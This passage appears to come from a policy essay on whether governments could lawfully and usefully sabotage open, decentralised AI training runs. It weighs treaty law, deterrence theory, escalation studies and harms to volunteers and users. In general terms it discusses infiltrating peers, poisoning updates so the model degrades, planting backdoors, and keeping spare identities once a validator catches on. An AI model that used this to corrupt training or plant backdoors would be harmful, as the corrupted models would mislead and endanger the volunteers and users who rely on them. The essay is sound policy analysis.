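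Germany was the hardest case, partly because it had recently learned that American intelligence had intercepted Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone calls. The United States notified about 15 countries but acted in only five or six. One former official asked Nakashima how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States.

The dispute helped delay the operation from late September until November. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) describes declassified files showing that at least one agency formally objected. Frustration with the process later contributed to new rules under President Trump that required less consultation between agencies.

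The episode is useful evidence about allies but a weak legal precedent. According to Nakashima, the officials argued mostly about relationships and American authority, not about whether international law required Germany's consent. Notice is also different from consent, since a government that has been warned may still object. Finally, the United States was fighting an armed group whose videos few governments wanted to protect, whereas Britain would be sabotaging ordinary people doing something legal.

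The American commanders could also leave a particular country's servers alone, whereas Britain could not poison the run without affecting France. Britain could warn French officials first, but they might refuse permission or tell the organisers.

### The cybercrime conventions and the people who do the work

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, requires its parties to make it a crime to intentionally damage, delete or alter computer data "without right". A country may limit the offence to cases of serious harm. Britain, France, Austria, Azerbaijan and Nigeria are parties.

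The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime contains a similar duty. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Britain and all six host countries have signed it, but the United States is not among the signatories listed in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The convention needs 40 parties to enter into force, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). By May 2026, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it.

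Neither convention directly forbids governments from sabotaging foreign networks. Both require countries to punish people who sabotage networks without permission. The Budapest drafters explained that the treaty's phrase "without right" leaves room for a government's lawful official acts, so Britain can exempt its own officers under British law. France has no duty to recognise that exemption, and its prosecutors could treat the officer who sent the corrupt updates as an ordinary hacker.

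The risk would differ between the six countries. Azerbaijan has declared that it will punish data interference under the UN convention only if it causes serious harm, and making a model slightly worse might not qualify. It has also said it will accept the convention as a legal basis for extradition. If the treaty enters into force, an officer could risk extradition when travelling through a country that had nothing to do with the training run.

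The officer might claim immunity, because states usually protect one another's officials from prosecution for official acts. How far this immunity covers secret sabotage on foreign soil is disputed. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour, and a photographer drowned. New Zealand caught two of the agents, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences. France later had to apologise and pay New Zealand $7 million.

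That attack was far worse than anything a corrupt update is likely to do. But it was also a government's attempt to sabotage a private group in a friendly country, and the agents went to prison even though they were following orders. Someone working from an office in Britain would be in less danger of arrest, as long as they were careful about where they travelled. American prosecutors have charged Chinese and Russian military officers with hacking since 2014, though most of them are unlikely to be arrested.

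### What an agreement to limit AI training would change

States could remove much of this uncertainty by agreeing to limit AI training. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, cites a 2023 proposal by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky for an international moratorium on frontier development. Even a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP might leave today's open runs lawful.

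For runs above the ceiling, the agreement could oblige each country to find and stop peers on its territory. A host country that knowingly did nothing would then be in breach even if the model had harmed no one, without anyone having to settle the general dispute about due diligence. Countermeasures would become a realistic option for a party injured by the breach. The EU also accepts in its declaration that any member of a group of states can hold another responsible for breaking a duty that protects the group's shared interest, although whether uninjured members may take countermeasures would remain disputed.

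The parties could also consent to infiltration in advance. A clause might allow an international body, or police from several countries, to disrupt a prohibited run that no single host could stop. Consent would remove the sovereignty objection as long as the operation stayed within the agreed terms. Each country would still have to change its own law to protect the people carrying out the operation.

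A treaty cannot bind a country that has not accepted it. If the other five hosts joined and Azerbaijan stayed out, corrupt updates would still reach Azerbaijani peers without Azerbaijan's consent. Yudkowsky wanted the members to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke its limits. The agreement could not make such a strike lawful, because the UN Charter's ban on force prevails over other treaties. The members would need a valid claim of self-defence or authorisation from the Security Council, which could also order every UN member to stop the training run.

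## Escalation, secrecy and harm to third parties

Governments sometimes retaliate for lawful acts and overlook unlawful ones, so the law is a poor guide to how they would react to a poisoned training run. The main argument that sabotage can be mild comes from writing about rival states.

### Sabotage as the restrained option

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before it could build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They think neither side dares to race far ahead because each knows this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

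States can show restraint because they have several steps available short of war. A state would begin by spying, then interfere secretly, for example by degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack computers, and only then consider bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that some sabotage would cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". Poisoning an open run from inside would be one of the lowest steps.

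Critics doubt that deterring AI projects with threats of sabotage would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that everyone recognises a missile launch and can see who launched it, whereas no single event shows that an AI project has gone too far. They also think a state might not dare to carry out its threat, since the United States suggested in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to secret sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

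Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so the prospect of sabotage can deter a project even if the victim wouldn't know who attacked. They also think a state need not announce exactly what would provoke it, because vague warnings also work. For example, nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response.

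### A target with no capital and no leader

Under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival's project because it fears being dominated by a rival that alone has superintelligence. The organisers of Covenant-72B published their model for anyone to download, so no country gained exclusive power from it. A government would have other reasons to fear a much stronger open model, such as its use by terrorists or a loss of human control. Hendrycks and colleagues treat terrorists separately, because deterrence requires an opponent who weighs the costs rationally, and recommend keeping dangerous capabilities out of their reach. Poisoning an open run is closer to that policy than to MAIM.

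Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, called MAIM's threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is self-defence against a bid for total power. This defence of MAIM is weaker when the targets are volunteers who give their model away, because they are not making such a bid.

A threat also works only if someone can comply with it. The Chinese government could order a Chinese laboratory to stop, but a member of an open run can only leave, not end the run. When the company behind Covenant-72B left its part of the Bittensor network, another group took over. Even if a government frightened off some members, it might still have nobody to negotiate with.

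Because today's open runs have no central site, the argument that sabotage avoids something worse mostly fails for them. Corrupting a model is milder than bombing a data centre, but a volunteer project has no data centre to bomb, and most of a government's other options are gentler than sabotage. It can write to the company that stores the updates, talk to the organisers or restrict the sale of chips.

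Two parts of the argument do apply to open runs. As Hendrycks and Khoja say, denial works without attribution, because a spoiled model is useless whoever spoiled it. Open runs are also easier to watch than state projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot reliably see one another's progress towards superintelligence. In a permissionless run, by contrast, anyone can join and download the current model, though they can't see what someone else later does with a copy in private.

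In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who appears to have co-written the MAIM paper writes that states should preserve their ability to disrupt AI projects even if training needs less centralised computing. The commenter suggests that states might agree to keep their chips in central places. Such an agreement could bind governments and large companies, but a scattered group of volunteers could not sign it.

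### What surveys and war games show about escalation

An open network has no army, so the danger of escalation comes from its members' governments. Most evidence suggests that governments and the public react less strongly to cyberattacks than to physical attacks.

In Good Authority, a political-science site, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe an experiment with almost 1,100 Americans. Each person read about an imaginary attack on American infrastructure. The researchers varied the severity of the damage and whether the attacker used computers, aircraft or nuclear weapons. When the attack killed thousands, 42% supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack, 55% in response to a conventional attack and 62% in response to a nuclear one.

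The reason for the gap is uncertain. Kreps and Schneider suggest that cyberattacks may seem less frightening, or that people may doubt anyone can identify the attacker. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites evidence that people respond similarly to cyber and conventional terrorism psychologically, which weakens the first explanation somewhat. Still, 42% is a large share of people, and the result is reassuring about a poisoned training run mainly because the poisoning would not have killed anyone.

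The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) reports a larger survey by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, with 2,993 usable responses from the United States, Russia and Israel. Participants advised one of two fictional nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. The crisis began with a cyber incident in some versions, and only some participants could choose cyber responses.

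| Country | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

In each country, the share choosing to escalate differed by less than three percentage points across the four versions. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations let states get out of a crisis without using force.

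Fischerkeller, in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises*, argues that the survey cannot support this. Participants decided whether to escalate before they saw their options, and the researchers had already labelled some cyber options as calming without measuring how the other side would interpret them. He also found that none of the disputes in the researchers' related dataset of real cyber incidents involved a military crisis.

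Fischerkeller prefers the evidence from six crisis games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, with 150 to 200 officials and experts as players. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after they had used conventional weapons, and some feared that cyberattacks could lead to nuclear war. The games are good evidence that officials worry about cyberattacks during a crisis, but much weaker evidence about the months of ordinary rivalry in which an agency would probably infiltrate a training run. Fischerkeller agrees with Jensen and Valeriano that cyber operations during ordinary rivalry have not led to war.

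*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) gives four reasons why cyber conflicts usually stay small, some of which apply poorly to open training runs.

| Reason | Does it apply to open training runs? |
|---|---|
| An attacker needs access to a suitable target, which can take a long time to get | Hardly, because an open run admits anyone with the hardware |
| The damage is uncertain, limited and often reversible | Usually, but nobody can repair every downloaded copy of a model with a backdoor |
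| An attack can use up secret tools and expose intelligence sources | Partly, because a banned peer is easier to replace than a secret software flaw |
| Governments rarely answer a cyberattack with force, because it does so much less harm than a physical attack | Yes |

The first row is the most worrying because a government could retaliate against an open training project by renting some chips and registering, whereas a retaliatory attack on a power grid might take months to prepare.

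Healey and Jervis (2020) describe the pessimistic view of the same history, in which attacks progressed over two decades from sabotaging Iranian centrifuges to disrupting British hospitals and cutting off electricity in Ukraine. Each attack may have stopped short of war, but states rarely returned to their earlier restraint. An agency that poisoned a lawful volunteer project would add a new kind of target, even if nobody retaliated.

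None of these studies tested a case like this one. Their hypothetical victims were states or national infrastructure, whereas the victims of a poisoned run would be private people in several countries at once, possibly including the attacker's own. The public might be indifferent to their losses. It might also be angrier if the attacker turned out to be a friendly government.

### Why a secret capability cannot deter

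An infiltrator succeeds by looking like an honest member, but an operation that stays hidden cannot discourage anyone from starting another training run. To deter people, the government has to reveal something about the operation, which the organisers can then use.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that a state loses less by revealing a secret military capability if its opponent cannot easily counter it, or if the state has others that do the same job. Infiltration is fairly easy to counter, because once organisers know how an agency got in, they can ban its peers, lengthen probation or admit only approved members. Open projects often share their code, so other networks could adopt the same fix within days. War on the Rocks, a security policy publication, has likewise argued that cyber weapons often lose their value once the attacker discloses them.

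The second condition is easier to meet. An agency could build three separate groups of identities, use one openly and keep two in reserve. That would require three sets of hardware, and the organisers might find the two in reserve once they knew what to look for.

A government could instead use the attack to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja write that early sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. But volunteers who see their model get worse may blame a software fault or someone trying to earn tokens without working. The government would have to explain the attack to them, which would help them defend themselves. Such signals seem to achieve little even between states, since Jensen and Valeriano concluded from the Atlantic Council survey that cyber operations are "weak instruments of coercion".

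An agency that relies on secrecy can also misjudge its own method, because it can't fully test it on a live run without risking exposure. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a war game about cyberattacks on nuclear forces with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Players' overconfidence in their ability to disable the other side's weapons was a greater danger than fear of their own weaknesses, which did not push them into using nuclear weapons first. A government that felt sure it could spoil any open run might similarly neglect other precautions and find out too late that the validator had rejected its updates.

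#### Suspicion as a deterrent

A government might not need to reveal anything specific to discourage participation in open runs. If people merely suspected that agencies had infiltrated them, some volunteers might stay away, and companies might refuse to use the models. Suspicion is easy to create, and it gives organisers no particular weakness to fix.

It probably wouldn't deter the people who build the models, though. If they believed that someone was spoiling one run in five, and that they could tell afterwards which ones, they would expect to need 1.25 attempts on average to get a good model. For a run like Covenant-72B, with about $1.8 million in chip rental, the expected cost would rise to $2.25 million, which determined organisers could accept. Members who are paid in tokens for each round might not care about the finished model at all, unless suspicion lowered the price of the tokens.

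Suspicion should affect cautious users such as banks more than the users a government worries about most. A criminal who wants help with one task, for example, can try the model and see whether it works. Suspicion would also fall on harmless projects, including those run by the government's own citizens, and would give every network a reason to improve its checks.

### How a spoiled run could become a wider dispute

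Organisers who discover an infiltrator may blame the wrong country. Suppose an American agency rents chips in Singapore and pays through a foreign company. The evidence would lead to Singapore, and organisers who expected Chinese interference might take that as confirmation. China's denial would not settle the question, because China would also deny involvement if it were guilty. The United States could correct the mistake only by admitting its own operation.

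Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people about retaliating when the attacker's identity is uncertain. In a typical question, intelligence services were 70% sure that China was behind one attack and 40% sure that Britain was behind another, and participants chose whether to retaliate and against whom. Retaliating against China on a 70% estimate would punish an innocent country three times in ten. Borghard and Lonergan are more optimistic about uncertainty, because investigating takes time and lets tempers cool. That seems right for an attack on a volunteer project when international tensions are low, but it is less reassuring during a confrontation over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make such a confrontation more likely to end in war.

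Even an agency that only watched a run could cause alarm. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains how a state may strike first because it mistakes spying for preparation to attack. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, considers the worst case, spying that touches nuclear forces. A training run is far less sensitive, but the confusion would be harder to resolve, because seven peers doing honest work in order to watch look exactly like seven peers building up a good score before an attack.

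An operation could also harm an ally. A French university that ran one Covenant-72B peer for 69 days, at $50 an hour, would have spent about $83,000. France would not break an alliance over losing that sum, but it might share less intelligence, a result that American officials feared in 2016 when they argued over attacking Islamic State's servers in other countries.

Sabotage can also spread well beyond its intended victims. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, reached companies around the world. Borghard and Lonergan cite losses of about $300 million each for the shipping company Maersk and for FedEx, and an estimated $10 billion in all. A corrupt update cannot copy itself between computers as NotPetya did, so its damage should stay much closer to the training run and the model's users.

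The last path is imitation, because a government that poisons foreign runs shows others that the method works and makes its own complaints less convincing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a clear American policy on deterring sabotage of the country's AI infrastructure, and notes that no government office is responsible for producing one. Such a policy would be harder to defend if the United States had sabotaged lawful projects elsewhere. Rivals could target Prime Intellect, the American company that organised INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2.

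Rivals may even reuse a state's own tools. North Korea's 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain, a close US ally, spread with the help of a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency.

### Harm to users and volunteers

If a sabotaged model still works reasonably well, the organisers may release it without knowing about the fault. People will then use it to write software, answer medical questions or build other models. The infiltrator knows about the fault but cannot warn these users without exposing the operation.

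Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese agents corrupting a leading coding model so that it adds security flaws to American software. Nobody notices for nine months, and companies then have to replace years of work because they cannot tell safe code from unsafe code. The scenario assumes that AI writes about 95% of new code at top American companies and that a few models dominate the market. An open model would probably have fewer users, but there would be no practical way to recall it. Others could adapt it and publish their versions under new names, and some users of those versions would never hear about the original fault.

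A backdoor adds the danger that someone else will find the trigger. A criminal who does can use it against anyone the agency that planted it could target. Plain sabotage is safer in this respect, but even a slightly worse model may give bad advice to someone who trusts it.

A government could reduce these harms by warning the organisers before they release the model. The organisers would lose the money and time spent since the last clean checkpoint, and users would not be harmed. But the warning would reveal the operation and help the organisers repair the damage.

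Infiltration wastes volunteers' computing time and, once exposed, makes every newcomer look suspicious in a system that depends on strangers accepting one another's work. Organisers would impose longer probation and ban peers on weaker evidence, so some honest members would lose their places and their pay. People who held the network's token could also lose money, even if they took no part in training.

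### Whether stopping a dangerous model justifies the harm

Defenders of sabotage can reply that these harms are small compared with what a dangerous model might do. This is a serious argument, and it is easy to write down. Let p be the chance that the model would cause a disaster that would not otherwise happen, H the harm from that disaster, s the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and C the harm from the sabotage itself. Sabotage does more good than harm if

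s × p × H > C

Suppose the disaster would cost $10 billion, about as much as NotPetya, and sabotage has a 10% chance of preventing it. If the only cost of sabotage is $2 million of wasted computing, it is worthwhile whenever p, the probability of the disaster without sabotage, is above 0.2%. If sabotage also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a dispute that costs $10 billion, its expected cost rises by $10 million and p must be above 1.2%. For a disaster that would kill millions of people, a much smaller p would be enough.

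The calculation favors sabotage only under assumptions that are hard to meet, including that the disaster would not happen without this particular model. Covenant-72B performed about as well on exam questions as a model that Meta had published in 2023, so spoiling it would have taken almost nothing away from a criminal. For a run like that, p is close to zero however large H is.

Sabotage must also prevent the disaster, not just postpone it. If the organisers restore a checkpoint and finish training two weeks later, s may be close to zero as well. A backdoor is worse, because it leaves the dangerous abilities in place and exposes the model's users to a new risk.

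Finally, the reply works only if the sole alternative to sabotage is doing nothing. If a government could stop the run by talking to its organisers, it would get the same benefit with less harm. It could also prepare for dangerous models that it fails to stop. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war, and resilience is also central to the plan in Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Both are about rivalry between states, but resilience should transfer to open models better than deterrence does. Fixing vulnerable software protects people whichever AI model a criminal uses to attack it, and the government can do it openly.
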